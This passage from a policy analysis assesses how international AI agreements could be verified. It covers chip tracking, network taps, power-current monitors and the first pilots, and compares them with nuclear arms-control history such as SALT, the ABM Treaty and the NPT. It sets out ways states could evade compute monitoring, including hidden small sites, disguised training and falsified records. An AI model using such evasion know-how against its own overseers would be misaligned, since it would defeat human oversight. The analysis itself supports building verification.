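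Some of the doubters were sincere. Before 1986 no American seismologist had been able to put instruments near the Soviet test site, and the Soviet Union had hidden a huge biological weapons programme. A senator could reasonably want better evidence than Soviet assurances. Someone could also sincerely doubt a method and still be glad of the delay. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that Soviet weapon scientists welcomed CORRTEX for much the same reason as Gaffney's colleagues did.

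In each case, governments became willing to accept the limit for reasons that had little to do with monitoring instruments, so the claim is too strong as a rule about cause. But verification did affect which limits they could accept and how quickly they could draft them. In 1994 the test-ban negotiators had a verification design that scientists had already tried out and corrected twice. If they had started from nothing, they might well have missed the few years when the main nuclear powers were willing to sign.

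This is a good reason to begin the technical work on AI verification before anyone agrees on a limit. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, and pilot tests have barely begun. A group like the one in Geneva could run trials between rival countries without asking their governments to endorse a treaty, but its members would need access to real data centres, as the seismologists needed real recordings. A government that says it can't trust a method should be asked to supply the data that would test it. If it refuses, better instruments probably won't change its position.

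## What can be verified about AI today and what has yet to be built

Inspectors under an AI agreement would need to establish where another country's chips are, what its declared data centres are running and that it has no large undeclared computing facilities. The scientists who prepared the nuclear test ban had to recognise an explosion, whereas nobody can see from outside a data centre what its computers are calculating. If the treaty also restricted research, inspectors would have to check that nobody was doing the prohibited kind. They could begin some of this work now, but for most of it researchers have only designs or small prototypes.

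### Chips, training runs and limits

Developers train an AI model by feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting it after each step. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, linked together in data centres. The same chips can also run a finished model for its users, which is known as inference, so an inspector can't tell from the equipment alone whether it is being used for training or inference.

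*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating computation instead of data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the number of operations is a rough measure of what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators rely on developers to report this figure, and Ansari found no independent technical check on such reports in the EU, the United States or Britain.

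*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them cap the number of operations used in training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If an H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a developer would need about 80,000 of them to pass the highest cap within a year, but only about 80 to pass the lowest. A stricter cap is therefore much harder to check, because satellites could probably find a site with 80,000 chips, while 80 would fit in a shipping container.

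### Finding the chips

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors visiting declared data centres, then using security cameras to check that the chips stay there. They think physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

Chips could also report their location remotely. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most about 150 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this as a new method for export controls and suggests using those controls to test tools for later AI agreements. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against tampering for use between rival states.

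It is harder to prove that nobody has chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organization, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

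Satellite photographs can help find larger data centres. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power demand of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones, which look much like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection limit rests on this one analysis of open sources, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They could not rule out that a government might hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

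New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies could register each chip before it reached a buyer. If they registered every new chip, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

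### What a declared data centre is running

Once inspectors know about a data centre, they have to check the operator's account of the work done there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), which draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, proposes six layers of verification for computing that involves thousands of chips over several months. The layers are largely independent, so an error or deception in one need not defeat the others.

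| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of each chip's activity | A state may not trust its rival's suppliers, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copies of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total computing, to compare with work that trusted computers have repeated | It probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
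| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other state's permission | Third parties can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues believe that any one of these layers, if fully developed, could be enough to verify compliance. The three that depend on people are available with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until much more research and testing has been done. A treaty signed now would therefore depend mainly on inspectors, informants and spies. Such sources can take many years to expose even a very large secret project, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

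*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, considered what states could verify under unfavourable conditions. It assumed that developers could train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computation required. It also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even those uses.

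Harack and colleagues' main finding is that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would require large investments. States could already verify a joint research project, for example, but not compliance with rules on what data centres compute, which the researchers think would be possible after five years of serious effort. One scheme would need monitoring devices in each data centre, plus a separate facility, verified by both sides, that could examine records without revealing their contents.

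They are less hopeful about verifying weapons and other mobile devices that use AI. Inspecting a drone's software could expose military secrets, and they expect only limited verification even after five years. They also find that research and policy work now could make later agreements cheaper and less intrusive to verify.

Baker's group and the Oxford group both conclude that verification of data centres is possible in principle, but their conclusions are not entirely independent. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote Baker and colleagues' working paper, also contributed to the Oxford report, as did Scher. The working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and both groups describe systems that nobody has built at full scale.

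### Recording traffic and repeating samples of the work

Some of the most detailed designs start with a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. Engineers can add taps to existing data centres, as Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out, so governments would not have to wait for a new generation of chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how taps could record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, fits the taps into a complete procedure:

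1. Inspectors confirm that all data going in or out must pass through the taps.
2. For each piece of data, a tap computes a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash.
3. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, with the times at which they arrived. The operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching data into a secure facility with no outside connection.
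5. Computers there check the data against the hashes, repeat the declared work and compare the results.
6. The facility releases only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the work matched the declaration.

The operator can also see everything the taps send to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives each side a copy of the light in the cable, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes are leaving. This matters because neither government would trust a processor the other had made.

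Random samples keep the cost down. If an operator has misreported a fraction p of its records and the inspectors test k of them, their chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1 per cent of a data centre's records are false, testing 3,200 records at random gives inspectors a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false ones, whether the data centre has produced a million records or a trillion. If only 0.01 per cent are false, the same chance requires about 32,000 tests. The operator doesn't know beforehand which records the inspectors will choose, so even a small risk of being caught may deter it from falsifying any if the penalty is large.

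The formula assumes that the test will detect any false record it checks. In practice, repeating an AI calculation may not give exactly the same output, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the method of comparison to other researchers. They also don't cover how to guard the building or find undeclared computers. Taps at the edge of a data centre are meant to stop the operator from secretly sending out the results of prohibited work, but they can't directly prevent the work itself.

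False alarms are a political problem as well as a technical one. A mismatch might mean cheating, a software fault or a memory error. If governments treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement could soon collapse, but if they excuse too many, cheating becomes safer. Cankaya wants extensive testing to find out what ordinary faults look like, followed by an agreed procedure for investigating any mismatches those faults don't explain.

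### Measuring the current

Inspectors might be able to use a simpler sensor to detect whether a chip is training a model at all. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work (inference and idling) and used it to flag any five-second stretch that looked different. The method therefore needed no examples of prohibited training, which would be hard to collect from a rival.

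The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise in five ways. When he ran it continuously, it caught all 188 test episodes of one such disguise, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This is a good result for one chip running a small model, but the method would be difficult to use on a large scale. If every chip produced false alarms at the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 1,100 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, and inspectors could combine readings from many chips, but they would still need far fewer false alarms per chip. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an opponent who adjusts to it.

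The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. With some faulty recordings, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors can run known training to check that the monitor reacts, but this exposed only some of these failures.

### The first pilots

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, is running its own pilot. It is combining network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200 chips to check claims such as that the chips are only running inference. The company says work is under way and gives no results.

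Lucid Computing, a start-up, is installing its own verification system on two servers with 16 H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project to check where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model is loaded. One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent. The institute will attack the system under a test plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad.

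Although Lucid is describing its own product, it calls the result "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites Amodo's progress review, which found that the algorithms had advanced well but that secure installation, physical security and audits were not on track. Attempts to break the repeated-computation method had not started.

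The independent attacks are the most valuable part of Lucid's plan. A developer's own demonstration proves little about what a hostile government could do, and other engineers could learn what to fix from a published failure. But an institute that agreed to host the equipment is still a cooperative partner. The Geneva seismologists had run trials across rival states, while neither AI company describes a pilot in which Chinese and American officials enter each other's data centres.

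### Restrictions on research

A treaty might also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions. Eight, such as rewards for whistleblowers and international search warrants, concern secret projects. Twelve, including resident auditors and AI programs that review code, apply to known organizations. Five would monitor declared chips for prohibited experiments, and three would prevent the spread of restricted algorithms and data and of AI systems that can do AI research. Scher says that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, because they discourage violations instead of detecting them.

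Some of these methods have long precedents. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, and the US securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than two billion dollars since 2010. Inspectors in an AI laboratory would have a harder task because they would have to judge whether a new idea counted as prohibited research. Scher deliberately leaves open where that boundary should lie.

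Small experiments are the main difficulty. Scher cites a study of the algorithms behind two leading models, which found that about half of the innovations needed less computing than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But researchers often need much larger experiments to learn whether an idea still works at scale, and those are easier to detect.

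Inspectors could also focus on people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to the most advanced AI, though he gives a range from thousands to tens of millions. He guesses that a legal ban would reduce such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. Automating research would weaken checks on people, because a government could copy AI systems that do research more easily than it could recruit human researchers. But closely monitoring those systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

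### What states could promise now

The table below applies these findings to five possible commitments. The label "checkable now" holds only if governments admit inspectors, and "after development" holds only if the methods survive independent attacks.

| Commitment | Checkable now | Checkable after development | No known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare data centres | Chip counts at declared sites; most sites above 10 megawatts that nobody is hiding | Registration of every new chip; remote checks on location | Proof that no small or well-hidden site exists |
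| Report incidents | Whether a warning channel works; incidents that become public | Comparison of reports with recorded activity at declared sites | Proof that a state has reported everything |
| Cap training computation | Whether a declared data centre is switched off | Whether active data centres stay below the cap | Reliable detection of small, undeclared training runs |
| Restrict research | Partial evidence from audits, interviews and whistleblowers | Code review and monitoring of experiments on declared chips | Reliable detection of small experiments |
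| Restrict deployment | Limited evidence from inspectors and staff | Whether declared data centres run only approved models | Detailed checks on AI in weapons without exposing secrets |

A promise to report incidents is harder to verify than it looks, because a government can stay silent about an accident that nobody else has noticed. Harack and colleagues rate a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies as unverifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable after five years. Even a basic reporting channel takes time to set up. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency notification mechanism in September 2026, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

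A complete shutdown is the strictest limit that states could check at known sites. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is drawing no power without learning what its owner had computed there. But few governments would accept idle data centres for long, since the same chips run useful services. Koopmanschap and Barten see finer verification methods as a way to let permitted work continue, which would make governments more willing to join.

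### How long it would take and what it would cost

The estimates differ mainly because some methods need new chips and others use existing ones. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. The most important ones for treaties, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model, were among the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. It would take another four years for enough chips with them to come into use. If work had begun when he published in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and early 2034.

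Devices for existing chips could arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then attach it to chips already in use. Cankaya's design requirements call for a system that governments could deploy in weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers already sell, but that time doesn't include development and testing.

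Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a data centre with $10 billion of equipment, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million. Nobody has shown that a full system would meet this target. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that developing a demonstration tap would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus fairly cheap materials. Any interested government could therefore pay for a prototype before deciding whether it wants a treaty.

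Verification may have drawbacks more serious than its expense. Besides the risk to secrets, Baker and colleagues warn that it could concentrate information and power. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, or how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement. These disputes could delay inspections even once the equipment works.

### Whether the tools will arrive in time

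Nuclear tests became easier to verify because instruments improved while the signals from explosions stayed strong. AI may become harder to verify, because better algorithms make a cap on computation out of date and also let a violator use fewer chips. Chips are also becoming more powerful, so the same amount of computing fits into a smaller building, and new training methods let distant sites work together. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Monitoring of known chips is less affected by these changes, since inspectors check each chip wherever it is.

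Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous capability needs 10,000 chips today and that the number halves every year. About 220 chips would be enough by the early date for on-chip meters, five and a half years after work begins, and about 40 would be enough after eight years. Inspectors might then have excellent tools for the data centres they know about but little chance of finding an unknown one that could be used to break the agreement.

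The same progress would also help those with the most chips, so large data centres would probably still produce the most advanced systems. Verification could therefore still help slow the leading developers after it could no longer keep a particular capability from everyone else. Whether this is enough depends on which danger the treaty is meant to prevent.

Gan (2026) shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* that an agreement could become harder to enforce over time even if its cap did not become obsolete. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause development, but their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months because it would have more chips. As the pause continues, the leader therefore has less time to discover a breach and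 respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring.

In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start. The exact figures mean little because Gan took several inputs from a fictional scenario and assumed how much each government values cooperation. His monitoring cost also leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a treaty should limit growth in the number of chips as well as their use, because the follower's catch-up time would shrink much more slowly if the stock stopped growing.

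Ansari worries that chip production will spread to more companies and countries before the new mechanisms are ready. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is unlikely in the next few years. If they are right, there is time to begin registering chips while a few firms still make nearly all of them. Registration doesn't require a way to verify what the chips are computing. Each year without it adds chips that inspectors may later have to find, so it is a poor choice to defer, even in a treaty that defers most other checks.

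## Making states keep a promise to agree

Nobody can force a government to accept a treaty, and courts ruling on article VI have done little more than repeat that states must negotiate. States that want the promised agreement therefore try to make it harder to go without one. They can put an end date on the first agreement, threaten to leave another treaty, review each other's progress in public, or hold back money, technology or trade.

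### An end date for the first agreement

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. According to the text in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, it barred new fixed launchers on land after 1 July 1972 and allowed up to 710 launchers on submarines for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The parties promised to "continue active negotiations" and aimed to conclude a fuller agreement as soon as possible.

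They also agreed that the temporary limits would not prejudice the terms of the next agreement, which made the unequal numbers easier to accept. Congress approved the Interim Agreement but urged the president not to accept inferior levels in a future treaty, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*.

Talks on SALT II began that November. In 1974 the two leaders expected to finish in 1975, according to their joint statement in *Vladivostok Agreement*. The two countries were still negotiating when the Interim Agreement was about to expire on 3 October 1977. On 23 September the United States announced that it would keep to its limits during the talks if the Soviet Union did the same, and Moscow made a similar announcement two days later.

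By then the successor agreement was close. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, telling President Carter that the talks had entered the "home stretch". The two sides were only 50 apart on one of the main limits, the number of missiles with several warheads, but they did not sign until June 1979.

The US Senate never approved SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments said they would observe it anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported that the White House would continue to do so after the treaty's end date in December 1985. President Reagan ended the policy in May 1986, after accusing the Soviet Union of violations in three reports to Congress, according to an official history reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021).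 By then, the two countries had relied on political promises instead of a treaty in force for more than eight years.

The freeze covered what satellites could see, which included missile silos but not the warheads inside. The United States had recently learned to put several warheads on one missile. *SALT Treaties* explains that SALT I did not restrict these missiles, so the number of warheads kept growing. The negotiators also deferred a limit on mobile land-based missiles. A protocol to SALT II would have banned their deployment for about three years, but the parties again left the longer-term rules to the next round, according to an American account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union began deploying mobile missiles in 1985. The two countries finally limited them in the START treaty of 1991, nineteen years after first deferring the question.

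An end date gives a state a reason to agree only if the state would lose by letting the limits lapse. Suppose a new agreement would be worth 5 points to each of two rivals. If the old limits had no end date, they would be worth 6 points to the leader, whose lead they protect, and 3 to the follower, so the leader would refuse the new agreement. If the old limits lapsed, the leader would get 2 points and the follower, now free to catch up, would get 7, so the follower would refuse instead. The end date brings agreement only if both states prefer the new terms to having no limits.

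### New START runs out

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The parties used the full extension in 2021, so they needed a new agreement by 2026 to keep any legal limit. Unlike SALT I, New START had no article obliging them to negotiate a successor. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the numerical limits.

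The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did too. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. If the deal existed, it produced no agreement. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source as saying there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, from October, describes the two countries as having no formal limits on their arsenals, no unspoken understandings and no talks on new arrangements.

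The United States had lost interest in a limit that left out China, whose arsenal was growing. Russia wanted future talks to take account of British and French weapons. Neither demand is unreasonable, but the three governments involved have much smaller arsenals and little reason to accept limits. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which cites the Russian broadcaster RT, France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. On 19 October President Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping.

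The different outcomes of 1977 and 2026 suggest that an end date alone does little to make states agree on a successor. In 1977 both governments expected to sign one soon and lost little by waiting under the old limits. In 2026 they had no draft, and at least one of them saw an advantage in being free of the limits. A two-country AI agreement could face the same difficulty if a third country started to catch up during its term.

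### A threat to leave another treaty

Article XI of the ABM Treaty, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, also obliged the parties to continue negotiating on offensive weapons. The United States wanted more than a duty to negotiate. On 9 May 1972 its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, said that if the parties did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years, American "supreme interests could be jeopardized", words that echoed the treaty's withdrawal clause. He added that such a failure would be a basis for withdrawing. FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* includes his statement.

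The statement was a clever way to attach a deadline to a duty that had none. It did not need Soviet acceptance, because each party could decide for itself when extraordinary events justified withdrawal. But the five years passed without a fuller agreement, and the United States stayed in the treaty.

The United States probably stayed in the treaty for two reasons. Leaving in 1977 could have wrecked talks that were close to success, and the United States had little use for the freedom it would have gained. Congress had voted in 1975 to close the country's only missile-defence site, which was expensive and could not have stopped a large attack. Withdrawal would also have let the Soviet Union build as many defences as it liked, so the United States still wanted the treaty, and a threat to leave is weak when the government making it wants to stay.

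The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. According to Finke, President Bush argued that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. By then, START had set the fuller limits that Smith had asked for, so their absence was no longer a ground for withdrawal.

Russia had made a similar link in the opposite direction. Its parliament approved START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force. The link had given the United States a reason to stay in the ABM Treaty, but the reason was too weak, and both treaties were lost. An AI agreement tied to a trade or arms treaty would carry the same risk.

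### Defences that nobody had invented yet

The ABM negotiators also had to deal with technologies they could not foresee, such as lasers that might destroy missiles. In Agreed Statement D, they agreed that if anyone created defences "based on other physical principles", the parties would discuss specific limits and adopt them by amending the treaty. Until then, neither side could deploy such a system. This was better than the Moon Agreement's promise, because a government that wanted to deploy the new technology needed the other's consent and could not gain the right to deploy it by stalling.

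The weak point was development and testing. Another article banned both for defences based at sea, in the air or in space, but in 1985 the Reagan administration, which was planning a defence partly based in space, claimed that this ban covered only the technology of 1972. It read Statement D as leaving both countries free to develop and test newer systems as long as they did not deploy them.

Many senators and former negotiators rejected this interpretation. Congress refused to pay for tests that depended on it, and the Clinton administration formally abandoned it in 1993. The rule against deployment had held, but the dispute over testing lasted eight years. A gap between the rules for deployment and those for earlier stages would matter more for AI, because training a system may create much of the danger. An interim rule that only prevented companies from releasing a new kind of system would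 leave them free to build it.

### Reviewing a promise with no deadline

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference 25 years after entry into force to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. States without nuclear weapons could use their votes at that conference, in 1995, to ask for more progress on disarmament. Some wanted renewable 25-year terms, which would have given them another opportunity in 2020.

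But more than 100 states supported a permanent extension. The conference adopted it without a vote, together with a set of promises on disarmament, stronger review conferences every five years and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The later conferences had mixed results:

| Conference | Outcome | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A complete test ban by 1996; immediate talks on ending production of nuclear material for weapons | Test ban adopted on time but not in force; no treaty on nuclear material |
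| 2000 | Thirteen steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals | The United States left the ABM Treaty, which the steps had promised to preserve |
| 2005 | No substantive agreement | Disputes over whether the steps of 2000 still counted |
| 2010 | A plan with 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament | New START entered into force; a planned conference on the Middle East did not meet in 2012 |
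| 2015 | No agreed document | The United States had objected to a new plan for a Middle East conference |
| 2022 | No agreed document | Russia had objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No agreed document | The treaty remains in force, with no renewed commitments |

The states that gave up the end date exchanged a legal power for political promises. The 1995 promises included a target date for the test ban but no penalty for breaking the others. The thirteen steps of 2000 set a five-year target for a treaty on nuclear material, but the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, has never negotiated one. A new government could also disown what its predecessor had accepted, as the Bush administration did with many of those steps.

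The end date let non-nuclear states threaten to end the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the threat was never very believable. Most of them valued the treaty because it kept their neighbours from acquiring the bomb, and if it had lapsed, they might have been in more danger than the nuclear powers. Renewable terms would have let them ask for concessions again, but with the same weak threat. They might have got more in 1995 by making permanent extension depend on something narrower that the nuclear powers could deliver, such as bringing the test ban into force.

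The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final draft to the members. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that he called a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons a very important reason, but also mentioned difficulties with other sections. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

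In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) notes that the last three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue and argues that conferences should not focus on such issues. Avoiding them would probably make documents easier to agree on, but it would not strengthen the disarmament promises. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the last draft no longer directly called for talks on a successor to New START. If Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the members would have approved a text that asked less of the nuclear powers than an earlier version.

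Consensus also protects the states under review, since each can block criticism of itself. Failure seems to have few consequences for them. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", while Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the missing document a tragedy (RIA Novosti, *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО*, 2026). In November, Khotcholava still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).

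The reviews have had some value. They gave non-nuclear states a regular occasion to ask for explanations, and the 2010 plan led the five recognised nuclear powers to report on their progress in 2014. Disappointment with the process also helped build support for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### Two readings of the warhead count

Governments and campaigners use the same figures to argue about whether the nuclear powers have complied with article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty entered into force in 1970, about 70,000 at the peak in 1986, and about 22,600 in 2010. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cited by Geo News, counted 12,241 in January 2025, 90 per cent of them in the United States and Russia. The counting methods differ somewhat, and the recent totals include retired warheads waiting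 for dismantlement, but neither could account for changes this large.

In the nuclear powers' favour, they have eliminated more than 80 per cent of the warheads that existed at the peak, and the total is about two-thirds lower than in 1970. Much of the reduction followed from negotiated agreements, and nobody expected disarmament to happen all at once.

Critics start the count earlier and point out that the total rose by more than 30,000 warheads in the treaty's first sixteen years, despite the promise to end the arms race at an early date. The large cuts came with the end of the Cold War, and many of the destroyed warheads were old or no longer needed. SIPRI estimates that the number of warheads available for use rose slightly between 2023 and 2025, but the continuing dismantlement of retired weapons hides this increase in the total. The nine nuclear-armed states have never held joint negotiations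 on eliminating their arsenals.

The critics have the better argument about cause. If the 25-year term had kept the nuclear powers reducing their arsenals, we would expect reductions to have slowed once it was gone. Instead, the total number of weapons kept falling for years after 1995 and levelled off only when relations between Washington and Moscow worsened. The favourable reading is still right that the weapons are gone, whatever the reason. We cannot tell from the figures whether anyone broke article VI, because the article sets no number and a state can negotiate or disarm without doing the other.

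### Holding back money, technology or trade

The Montreal Protocol's trade measures made it expensive for states to stay out of the treaty. Ukraine's promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer parallel to a promise of later agreement. The break-up of the Soviet Union left about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state "in the shortest possible time", but in November 1993 its parliament declared that it did not consider itself bound by that promise.

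The United States and Russia had things that Ukraine needed, and in January 1994 the three countries' presidents agreed on an exchange in stages. Over ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would send Ukraine nuclear power-plant fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States promised at least $175 million to help with dismantlement. Russia also refused to bring START into force until Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine joined in December 1994, START took effect the same day, and the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

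This worked very well as a way to get a promise kept. Because the exchange happened in stages, neither side had to deliver everything first. But the United States, Britain and Russia also assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders, and Russia broke that assurance in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine had traded something it could not easily get back for a promise that others could withdraw. Other governments are likely to remember this when someone offers them benefits for accepting limits.

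The same kind of pressure failed with India. After its first nuclear test in 1974, several countries restricted nuclear exports to it, and in 1992 the main suppliers agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to non-nuclear states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. India refused, developed its own reactors and tested weapons again in 1998. Indian power plants later ran short of uranium because of the restrictions. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India after it agreed to inspections at its civilian plants only, so a large country that held out got much of the benefit without joining.

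Ukraine could also meet the condition on its own, because the treaty it had promised to join already existed. If states have instead promised to negotiate a new agreement, one of them might offer every reasonable compromise and still lose money or technology because another refused. Withholding benefits is fairer, and probably more effective, once there is a text that each government can accept separately.

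### What an AI agreement could hold back

In Finke's scenario, material factors would do little to bind the great powers. They would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter more to them if they expect to keep gaining from trade. But an agreement could make some of those gains depend on joining its later stages.

Advanced chips are the strongest material incentive, because few companies can make them and a country needs new ones to keep up. They are also a risky reward, because a chip that runs a hospital's software can also help train a prohibited model, whereas the reactor fuel that Russia sent Ukraine was not suitable for bombs. The supplier can stop further shipments but cannot easily take back chips it has already delivered.

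Offering computing time in a foreign data centre avoids much of this problem. The host keeps the equipment, can limit how much computing a customer uses, and can end access within hours if a government breaks its promise. But the customer would depend on a foreign supplier and might have to trust it with sensitive data, so the offer is more attractive to smaller countries than to China or the United States.

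Access to a company's most capable models is just as easy to withdraw. This access is less valuable when competitors openly release models that are nearly as good. Granting it could also increase the danger if the models helped the recipient develop better AI.

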